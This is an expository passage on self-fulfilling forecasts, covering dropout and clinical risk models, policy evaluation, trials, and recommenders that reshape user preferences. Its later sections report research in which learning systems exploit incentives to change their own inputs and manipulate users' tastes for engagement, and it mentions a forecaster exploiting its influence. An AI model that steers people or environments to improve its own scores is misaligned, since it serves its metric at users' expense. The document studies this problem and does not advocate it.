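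The model also seems to have become worse at telling pupils apart. This is usually measured by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen dropout had a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen graduate, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Outreach lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.60 because it makes the two types of pupil more alike. The Brier loss improves slightly, from 0.165 to 0.145, because graduation is now more certain. An official who retires any model whose AUC falls would retire this one, and 100 fewer pupils would graduate each year.

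The AUC can also rise when a policy does harm. Suppose the district used to give every pupil outreach but now has to save money, so it keeps outreach only for the pupils most likely to graduate.

| Outreach before | Outreach after | Graduation rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Type A | 75% → 85% | 0.70 → 0.60 |
| Everybody | Type B | 85% → 75% | 0.60 → 0.70 |
| Nobody | Type B | 75% → 75% | 0.70 → 0.70 |
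| Everybody | Type A | 85% → 85% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

### Models that predict well and do harm

Hospitals can make the same mistake as a district that saves its outreach for the best prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones. These patients now die even sooner, which makes the model better at separating patients who survive from patients who don't.

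The mathematical results cover a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat everybody or nobody, and now treats only patients whose forecast is above some threshold. If the hospital treats the patients with the better forecasts, and the treatment makes nobody's prospects worse, the AUC can't fall.

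A rise in the AUC can mean that patients are doing better or worse, depending on the old policy. Only one group's treatment has changed, so a wider gap between the groups means either that the group with better prospects has improved, because the hospital used to treat nobody and now treats them, or that the group with worse prospects has declined, because the hospital used to treat everybody and no longer treats them. This is true however accurate the model was on old records, so even an excellent score there doesn't guarantee that using the model will help.

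In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose even when treatment effects weren't extreme, sometimes by more than 0.1. Doctors do use some forecasts to avoid overtreating patients with poor prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer as an example, but they give no evidence that it has harmed anyone.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after the hospital starts using it, it has not changed the outcome it predicts. When a model is calibrated, the average outcome equals the average forecast. If the mix of patients is the same before and after, the average forecast is the same too, so the average outcome can't have changed. The stronger result in their setting is that, for each group, either the treatment is the same as before or it makes no difference on average.

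The paper's conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far when treatment uses resources or has side effects. A district that gives everybody outreach and then stops giving it to type B makes 500 fewer contacts a year with the same number of graduates, and its model stays perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a hospital that stopped giving radiotherapy to patients whose tumours don't respond would spare them the side effects without changing their survival.

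The theorem also means that calibration can reveal a harm that does not show up in the AUC. In the district that kept outreach only for type B, the model had learned a 20% dropout risk for type A students, but 40% of them now drop out. If more students drop out than the model forecast, outcomes have got worse since the old records, and if fewer do, outcomes have improved. This comparison doesn't show why outcomes changed, because a recession or a new headteacher could have the same effect as the model.

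The researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* broadly agreed with the paper. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon, described a hospital that reserves intensive rehabilitation after knee replacements for patients with good forecasts. The other patients then recover slowly, which seems to confirm the model's forecasts. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said that the British health service doesn't yet use such models widely, and that the problem is less serious for diagnostic tools. This seems right, because treatment can't change whether a patient already had a tumour on the day of the scan. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, called for human oversight, but this would not have helped much in the radiotherapy example if the doctors in charge saw only the forecasts and the deaths that confirmed them.

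### Measuring the policy

The district wants more pupils to graduate, so it can measure graduation directly. The *policy value* of a rule for acting on forecasts is the average result for the people affected when staff follow the rule. Here it is 75% for no outreach, 85% for outreach to type A only, 75% for outreach to type B only and 85% for outreach to everybody. Policy value can also include costs. If each contact costs a twentieth of what a graduation is worth, the policy value falls to 80% for outreach to everybody and 82.5% for outreach to type A only.

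The district may be able to estimate these values before it changes anything. Suppose it gave outreach to a random 20% of pupils in an earlier year.

| Pupils | Number | Graduated |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, outreach | 100 | 80 |
| Type A, no outreach | 400 | 240 |
| Type B, outreach | 100 | 90 |
| Type B, no outreach | 400 | 360 |

To evaluate "outreach to type A only", the district picks out the pupils whose treatment happened to match that rule: type A pupils with outreach and type B pupils without. Of these 500 pupils, 440 graduated, or 88%. This figure is too high because it contains four times as many type B pupils as type A. Inverse probability weighting, which made advisers honest in decision markets, also corrects this imbalance. Each type A pupil had a 20% chance of getting the matching treatment and so counts as 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 pupils. Each type B pupil had an 80% chance and counts as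 1.25. The estimate is

(80 × 5 + 360 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000 = 85%.

The same calculation for "no outreach" gives (240 × 1.25 + 360 × 1.25) ÷ 1,000 = 75%. Without ever following the rule, the district has learned that it would add ten percentage points.

The estimate is reliable only if chance, or something in the records, explains who received outreach. Suppose half the type A pupils are keen on school, and 75% of them graduate without outreach and 95% with it. For the other half, the rates are 45% and 65%, so the averages are still 60% and 80%. If counsellors had given all 100 type A places to keen pupils, 95 would have graduated, and the same weights would put the value of the rule at 92.5%. Nobody could detect the error from the records unless they included which pupils were keen.

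Every type of pupil must also have had some chance of each treatment. If the district had always sent outreach to pupils above a fixed risk and to nobody else, it would have no records of similar pupils who were treated differently, and weighting could not replace them. Very small chances make the estimate imprecise. When a random 20% of pupils receive outreach, the estimated gain of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15. If 2% had received it, they would have included only ten type A pupils, each would count as 50, and the interval would run from about −3 to 23.

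Finally, the new policy has to resemble the old one in everything except who gets help. In the records, counsellors contacted 200 pupils. Under the new rule, they would contact 500, and if they had the same number of hours, each pupil would get less than half as much attention. Contacting one pupil may also affect another's chances, and next year's pupils may differ from last year's.

A different error comes from using the same data to choose a rule and to judge it. Suppose an analyst tries 20 rules, none of them better than the present policy, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 2.4 points. The best of the 20 will look about 4.5 points better on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines a version of this error in which analysts use a statistical model to estimate what would have happened under the other treatment. If the model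 greatly overestimates the benefit of outreach for some group, the chosen rule will recommend outreach for that group, and the same overestimate will then inflate the rule's measured benefit.

A plain forecast is usually tested on records that were kept out of its training. This doesn't work directly for policies, because a record shows whether a pupil graduated but not whether she would have graduated under the other treatment. If past treatment was random, the district can choose its rule using half of the records and evaluate it by applying the weights to the other half. Otherwise, it can at least check how much the answer depends on the method. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), on clinical forecasting, recommends checking whether a policy still appears to improve outcomes under a different estimator and when the analysis includes only patients with enough comparable cases.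 It also proposes a small randomised study of patients for whom either treatment is reasonable, to benchmark the estimates from records.

### Trials of the whole system

A randomised trial needs fewer assumptions. It has to include everything that will be in place after launch, such as the staff who read the forecasts, the help they offer and the time they have to give it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best design is a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly assign some doctors access to the model and compare their patients with those of the other doctors. Patients whose doctor ignores the forecasts stay in the comparison, because some doctors will ignore them after launch too.

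Randomising individual pupils or patients would be cheaper, but the results are misleading when advice about one person affects another. Suppose the district offers outreach to a random half of type A pupils, and counsellors make time for it by cutting the informal help they used to give everyone. The graduation rate falls from 60% to 50% in the comparison half, while 80% of the outreach half graduate. The trial's estimated gain is 30 points, but the graduation rate of type A pupils as a whole has risen by only five, from 60% to 65%.

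Spillovers can also hide a benefit. A counsellor who learns from the model that autumn absences are a bad sign may start to look for them among the comparison pupils too. The trial should therefore randomise units large enough to contain the spillovers, such as whole schools if counsellors divide their time among a school's pupils, or whole hospitals if wards compete for the same beds.

Assigning large units, such as whole schools, makes a trial more expensive because people in the same unit resemble each other, so the trial needs more of them. If a trial assigns whole schools, includes 200 pupils from each, and 2% of the variation in results lies between schools, it needs about 5 times as many pupils as a trial that assigns pupils individually (1 + 199 × 0.02 ≈ 5). A trial also can't measure an outcome until it happens, which is why the two American trials of dropout warnings ended without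 a result on graduation.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of unit. A trial that compares "model and outreach" with "no outreach" would show a gain of 10 points in the district. But if the district gave outreach to a random half of its pupils, without any model, 80% would graduate, which is already a gain of 5 points. Only the other 5 points come from knowing where to send the outreach. A district deciding whether to buy the model needs a third group of schools that get the same number of counsellor hours but distribute them without the model, either at random or by a simple rule such as last year's absences.

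Some forecasts reach everybody at once, which leaves no comparison group. A national newspaper, for example, can't show its forecast of a bank run to only half of its readers, because readers talk to each other. It could withhold the forecast in randomly chosen weeks, as with the counterfactual oracle, and compare those weeks with the others. But bank runs are rare, so the newspaper would have to track many banks for many years.

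### Forecasting the risk without treatment

A trial shows whether a system helps, but not whether the 40% in the forecast is right. Doctors and counsellors often need to know that too, because a person who would do well untreated may not need treatment. They need a forecast for each option, which most medical models don't provide. These models are trained on records in which some patients had already received the treatment in question, so they predict what will happen if doctors keep treating patients as before.

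*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes the well-known case of a model built to find pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was low enough for doctors to treat them at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that forecast would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

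Adding the treatment to the model as an input doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people, includes whether someone takes medication for high blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, with certain blood pressure and cholesterol readings, it predicts a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11%. People who take the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model leaves out. That history, rather than any harm from the medication, explains the higher prediction.

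Training the model only on people who had the treatment doesn't help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main purpose of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it. Patients whom doctors had judged unsuitable were missing from the data, and they may differ from the treated patients in ways that none of the models accounted for. Van Geloven and colleagues ask developers to state which treatment decision their model is meant to inform, who received the treatment in the data, and under what treatment the forecast holds.

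Once treatment has begun, it is hard to test a forecast of the risk patients would face without it. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) compares several ways to do so. Using everyone's results counts people whom the treatment saved as forecasting errors. Using only untreated people avoids this, but they may not be typical. Weighting can correct for that unless doctors treated everyone above a fixed score, which is common. A hospital could suspend the treatment for a while, but patients would go without it and the staff who provide it would need other work. If someone has already run a randomised trial, its control group provides a fair test.

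Including the treated group makes fuller use of an expensive trial, but it can distort the evaluation of a model. In the school district, the AUC is 0.70 among pupils without outreach and 0.60 among pupils with it. If each group contains half the pupils, simple averaging gives 0.65, which understates how well the model identifies pupils at risk. Averaging can also rank a worse model above a better one. Treated people who still have the bad outcome are disproportionately those the treatment couldn't help, so a model that gives these people high scores can rank above one that is better at finding people at risk.

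Chen and colleagues correct this by reweighting the treated group to resemble people who received no treatment. They average the results of two methods. The first uses the control group to estimate how likely the outcome would have been for each treated person without treatment, and weights that person by the estimate. The second starts from what happened to the treated people and removes the estimated effect of the treatment. In simulated trials, and in one they built from records of urinary infections, the combined method picked the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. But it needs good estimates of the untreated risk or the treatment effect, which are hard to get from the small trials that most need the extra data.

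Without a trial, evaluators can apply similar weights to ordinary records. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) adapts calibration and the AUC to measure how a model would perform if everybody, or nobody, had received a given treatment. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) does the same for records that follow patients over several years, dropping each patient once their treatment departs from the one being evaluated. Both methods need the same assumption as the district's estimate of policy value, in this case that the records contain whatever led doctors to treat one patient and not another.

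### After launch

A successful trial doesn't settle the matter for good, because staff, pupils and treatments change. But once every type A pupil gets outreach, the district can no longer see what happens without it. It can keep a comparison group by withholding outreach from a few pupils chosen at random. If it left out 1 type A pupil in 20, or 25 pupils a year, about five fewer pupils would graduate each year. The estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way after one year, and about 10 after four.

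A lottery does no harm when there isn't enough help for everyone. If the counsellors can reach only 400 of the 500 type A pupils, the district has to leave out 100 anyway. Choosing those 100 by lot doesn't reduce the number of graduations, since the model's predictions don't distinguish between type A pupils, and it gives the district a comparison group four times as large.

The loss of comparison cases also affects companies that test AI systems before release. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that at first tests every change to its customer-support agent both offline, where a judge scores the agent's answers, and on live customers. Once the offline scores seem to predict the live results, the company launches high-scoring changes directly and tests only the doubtful ones on customers. If high scores later stop leading to solved problems, the company won't find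 out, because it now runs live tests only on the doubtful changes. The paper proposes sending a random fraction of the changes that would have launched directly to a live experiment, along with some that the company would have rejected, if necessary.

Without such cases, a model can repeat a mistake indefinitely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, but nobody notices because none of them receives it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a forecast can hinder learning even when it doesn't change the outcome, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway.

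Many medical researchers recommend retraining a model when its accuracy slips, but this can make outcomes worse. Suppose the district offers outreach to every pupil with a predicted dropout risk above 30%, and retrains the model each year on the latest results. In the first year, type A pupils get outreach, and 20% drop out. The new model therefore predicts a 20% risk for them, so nobody gets outreach, and 40% drop out. The next model predicts a 40% risk for them, and outreach resumes. The graduation rate alternates between 85% and 75%, and each model is wrong about type A in the year the district uses it.

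*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This would stop the alternation if the district still had enough pupils whom no forecast had affected. Leaving pupils out at random would work well, but letting counsellors choose whom to leave out would bring back the problem of hidden selection.

Regulators have concentrated on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed two documents from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, and one from the European Medicines Agency, all from 2021 to 2023. Under all three, developers are expected to monitor a model after launch, but mainly for how well it predicts. Monitoring only the AUC would flag a problem in the district that helped 100 pupils to graduate, but not in the one that kept 100 pupils from graduating.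 Simpson said in April 2025 that regulation around the world still focused on accuracy.

Monitoring could instead track outcomes for the people affected, including those in groups that might lose treatment. It could also record whom staff treat and how often they overrule the model. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* recommends tracking policy value as well as calibration. It also recommends that a system withhold its advice, or pass the case to a human, when it has data on too few comparable patients.

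### What backtests and tournaments leave out

Most published scores for AI forecasters come from tournaments and backtests. In a *backtest*, the forecaster answers questions about past events, using only information from before they happened. This is quick and inexpensive, but the answers can't have influenced the events. In practice, tournament forecasts don't influence events either, as we saw with the Metaculus Cup.

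A backtest therefore can't show how an influential forecaster will behave. Training on old records doesn't favour an honest forecaster over one that would exploit its influence, and testing on them doesn't distinguish the two either, so the newspaper wouldn't know which one it was hiring.

Backtests of trading forecasts have a related problem, because they assume that the investor could have bought at the recorded price. If a share stood at $100 and rose to $102 the next day, the test shows a gain of 2%. But if thousands of customers receive the same forecast and all try to buy, they may push the price to $102 within minutes, and most of them will gain nothing. As the forecaster becomes more popular, its old results become a worse guide to what a new customer will earn.

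Backtests could test advice better if they used the results of randomised trials that the forecaster hasn't seen. The testers would describe a trial and ask the forecaster to predict the result in each group. For type A pupils, the correct graduation rates are 80% with outreach and 60% without. A forecaster that had learned from a district where counsellors picked the keen pupils for outreach might predict 95% and 56%. Questions about how many pupils will graduate in that district wouldn't expose the error, because the forecaster would answer them correctly. Testing against trTrial results still wouldn't show how people react to the forecast itself. For example, a counsellor might read "60%" and give up on a pupil.

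To include that reaction, a tournament would have to give its forecasts to people who act on them. The organisers could randomly assign each school district one of several competing systems, and the system whose districts had the highest graduation rate would win. This would measure policy value directly, but it would require a large sample. If about 85% of pupils graduate, the organisers would need about 20,000 pupils for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between two systems, or about 100,000 if they assigned whole schools of the kind described above. An ordinary tournament needs only a few hundred questions, so the organisers could use one first to eliminate poor forecasters and run the larger test on only a few systems.

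## What counts as success when recommendations change what people want?

A recommender is a program that chooses which videos, posts or products an app shows to each person. For every item it could show, it forecasts how likely the person is to click, or how long she will watch, and it puts the items with the highest scores at the top. It then records what she does and uses the record to improve its next forecasts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's program of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. Such reactions are usually called *engagement*.

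People can't click on a video they never see, so these forecasts influence their own outcomes. A recommender can also change what people want, which stayed fixed in the earlier examples. Depositors wanted to keep their money and patients wanted to live, whatever the forecast, so we could tell whether a forecast had served them. If a feed changes what a person wants, someone has to decide whether to judge the feed by her old wants or her new ones.

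### How chance becomes a preference

Suppose a video app has a new user who likes cooking and football equally, and clicks on half the videos she sees on either topic. On the first day, the app shows her ten videos on each topic. After that, it shows her ten videos a day, all on the topic with the higher estimated click rate.

| | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of a click | 50% | 50% |
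| Clicks on the first day | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Estimate after the first day | 60% | 40% |
| Videos shown over the next ten days | 100 | 0 |
| Total clicks (expected) | 56 of 110 | 4 of 10 |
| Estimate after eleven days | 51% | 40% |

She has now clicked on 14 times as many cooking videos as football videos, so her history makes her look like a cooking fan. The app's estimate for cooking is now nearly correct, but its estimate for football is stuck at 40% because it has stopped collecting evidence about football. The app will show her football again only if its estimate for cooking falls below 40%, and there is about an 85% chance that this never happens.

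The chance of a tie on the first day is 18%, so of 1,000 users with identical tastes, about 410 would start the second day with only cooking and about 410 with only football.

So far nobody's taste has changed, and occasionally showing a football video at random could reveal the app's mistake. But people often grow to like what they see. Suppose each day of cooking videos moves the user's chance of clicking on cooking 5% of the remaining way towards 90%, and her chance of clicking on football 5% of the remaining way towards 10%. After 30 days, she clicks on 81% of cooking videos and would click on 19% of football videos. Random football videos would now confirm that she prefers cooking, and that preference is real even though it began with a difference of two clicks.

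A person's tastes depend on everything she has seen so far, so the same feed can affect her differently in January and in June. The response functions in the earlier sections can't describe this, because they depend only on the current forecast. A printed figure of 60% had the same effect on depositors whatever the newspaper had printed the week before. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory of performative prediction makes the same assumption, although some extensions drop it.

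### Two ways to predict better

Over those 30 days, the app also became better at forecasting clicks. When the user clicked on half of what she saw, even a perfect estimate of the click probability had an expected Brier loss of 0.25. By the end, that expected loss had fallen to about 0.15. A recommender can raise its accuracy by learning people's tastes or by making those tastes easier to predict. An accuracy score rewards both, just as it rewarded the newspaper's forecaster for making a bank run more certain.

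Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied which learning methods exploit the second way. In one of their first, very simple tests, a program has to guess two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guesses are 0 and 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. The program can therefore give up some accuracy now for more accuracy later.

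Programs that learned by ordinary small corrections didn't do this. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad guess, although the task and the scoring hadn't changed. A program that happened to make its own future easier got better scores, so the method copied it.

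Training a system to maximize only its next result may not stop it from acting in ways that improve later ones. In another test, a program could gain half a point in each round but would then lose a whole point in the next. A program that maximizes only its score in the present round should always take the half point. In three runs out of five, Q-learning, the method that estimates a score for each possible action, declined it 80 to 90% of the time, even without any selection among copies. The program tended to repeat its actions, so rounds in which it declined usually followed other such rounds and had higher scores. Q-learning therefore gave declining a higher estimated score, although the benefit came from having declined in the previous round.

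The last experiment simulated a news site. Seeing an article on a topic made readers more interested in that topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience changed faster too, and typically ended up with only one type of reader. Fybish and Susnjak call this kind of process a *sampling feedback loop*, in which a group shrinks in the training data and may eventually disappear from it. The site's accuracy then looks excellent partly because the readers it predicted badly have left.

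Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site. The news results need caution because the simulation assumed that articles change readers, and readers' interests drifted under ordinary training too. Selection increased the drift only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The experiments show that a company can create an incentive to change its users just by choosing a different training method, but not how often companies have done so.

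### Forecasting the change before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that before launching a new recommender, companies forecast how it will change people's tastes. The method trains a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates a person's current tastes, simulates her choice from the list the new recommender would show her, updates its estimate of her tastes, and repeats.

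The company also needs a way to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues penalised recommenders for moving people's tastes far from two reference points that they considered fairly safe, without trying to define a good change. One is the tastes people had at the start. The other is the tastes they would have developed if the app had shown them items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural" shifts.

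They tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes they could observe. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

| What the recommender maximised | Users' tastes at the time | Their initial tastes | Their tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
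| Long-run engagement, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned for long-run engagement scored highest when judged by the tastes its users had acquired, but slightly below zero when judged by the tastes they started with. The recommender that considered only the next item also changed tastes, but less. Penalties largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though few companies would agree. A recommender trained on the estimated model of users, without access to their true tastes, did almost as well on the three measures combined.

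Carroll and colleagues made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a planning recommender could gain from manipulating users. They also supplied the model with the rule by which tastes lead to choices. Nobody knows that rule for real people or can look up their true tastes to check the forecast.

Both papers are early work on invented users. Some later researchers try to infer what real people value on reflection. Milli and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Agarwal and others that uses when people return to a platform, because a return visit is more deliberate than a click, though it may also be a habit the platform created. Other researchers have measured how much platforms influence real users, without trying to model their tastes.

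### How far a platform can move its users

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of this influence. To calculate a platform's *performative power*, researchers list the changes it could make, such as new ways of ranking videos. For each change, they estimate how much it would alter each user's behaviour, and average over all users. The performative power is the largest of these averages.

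Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of news a day, and under a new ranking they would watch 10, 35 and 25 minutes. Their watching changes by 0, 15 and 5 minutes, an average of about 6.7, so the platform's power over news watching is at least that large. It could be greater, because some other ranking might have more effect. Increases and decreases don't cancel out, so a platform that got half its users to watch more and half to watch less would have power even if total watching stayed the same.

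Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform with little performative power can gain little by steering its users, so it may as well learn from the data it has. In their model, a monopoly has the most power if it can treat each person differently, while two firms with interchangeable services can have none. Social networks are rarely interchangeable, since a person who leaves one may lose touch with friends there.

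The measure requires only an estimate of what a change would cause, not a theory of the market or of users' minds. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied it to online search. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. To measure how much the arrangement of results affects clicks, the researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged them at random. More than 80 people used it over five months and made about 57,000 searches. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks on average. When it also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss was 66%.

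These effects are large, but they are on clicks. Someone who clicks on a different result because it is now at the top may still want what she wanted before. Hardt and colleagues warn that inferring harm from power takes further argument. The definition also allows outcomes other than clicks. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, suggests measuring how a change in ranking affects the wellbeing of the people who make videos.

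### Experiments on social feeds

Milli and colleagues investigated what kinds of tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking selects. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown to each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of them without knowing which were which. The tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Users also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17).

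The users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked the political ones less (by 0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore seems to hold people's attention with political tweets they would rather not see. But Milli and colleagues didn't change anyone's feed, so their study can't show whether seeing such tweets for months changes people.

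To test that, researchers have to alter real feeds, which usually requires the platform's cooperation. Platforms rarely give it (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, researchers showed some users the newest posts first and found no effect on political polarisation.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) worked without the platform's help and targeted a narrower kind of content. They recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or hostility to the other party. The extension could move any post that expressed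 at least four of them. The feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, some people had far fewer of these posts near the top of their feeds, others had more, and two comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their comparison group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The preprint equates each change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. These are large changes for one week, though the intervals include effects close to zero.

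The extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down the feed in one experiment and added only 11 a day in the other, yet the effects were about equal. Adding a few hostile posts may have as much effect as moving many down, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The study also doesn't show whether the effects last, or what would happen if X changed everybody's feed and people began to write different posts in response.

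Reposts, likes and time on the site didn't differ significantly between the groups. A platform that tracked only engagement might therefore never notice that it had changed how its users felt about half the country.

### Whose preferences count?

Judged by engagement, the app in the cooking example is a success, because its user now clicks on 81% of videos instead of 50%. Engagement is useful as a standard because it records what people do when other things compete for their time, and every user supplies it every day. Someone who claims to want documentaries but always watches football may just be giving a respectable answer. But by this standard, an app gets as much credit for changing a taste as for satisfying one. As Carroll and colleagues point out, an app could replace all of a user's preferences and still score well, as long as she kept clicking.

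Asking people what they want to see gives more weight to their considered judgement. Milli and colleagues built an imaginary feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. They contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents as before. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility largely avoided this problem, though a platform choosing from millions of posts might get different results. A more basic objection is that the feed has already influenced the people being asked, so after a month of cooking videos the user will honestly say that she wants cooking.

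Judging every feed by the tastes she had before she joined avoids this defect, because the company then gains nothing by changing them. By that standard, the month of cooking was worth no more than a month of football or a mixture of the two. But the company would also get no credit for introducing her to music she comes to love, and a recommender that maximised this score might try to stop her tastes from developing at all. Comparing her with someone who saw a random feed allows for some change, but a random feed isn't neutral. If 70% of the videos on the app are about football, a random feed will nudge people towards football. Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of removing the reward for changing people's preferences without adding a reward for preserving them. People could still change their minds because of a good argument.

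We could instead ask whether people are glad of the change afterwards. This test counts the music as a success, and it leaves the judgment to the person who has to live with the result. But people tend to approve of their new tastes. The cooking fan is glad that she discovered cooking, and if two clicks had gone the other way, she would have been just as glad that she discovered football. Like the three correct forecasts of the bank run, each outcome confirms itself. Her approval would be more convincing if she had also agreed beforehand to the kind of change the app would make, or if she still approved after learning how it had chosen her videos. Neither test is perfect, since few people can judge an interest before they have it.

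Measured welfare, such as sleep, mood or loneliness, doesn't depend on what people say they want from a feed. A company could run a randomised trial to compare the policy value of two feeds on these measures. This is the best way to detect a feed that people choose, enjoy and even defend while it makes their lives worse. But someone has to choose the measures, and users may reasonably object if a company overrides their wishes to improve their mood scores. Whether a feed appears to improve users' lives can also depend on when they are asked. In the experiment on X, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while they were reading, but the researchers found no significant difference when they asked about the whole week afterwards.

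A company can combine several standards, as Carroll and colleagues did when they gave equal weight to current tastes, initial tastes and tastes after a random feed. Choosing the weights is a value judgement, but sometimes the answer doesn't depend much on it. In their simulation, the unpenalised long-run recommender would score better than the penalised one only if current tastes had more than five times the weight of each of the other two.
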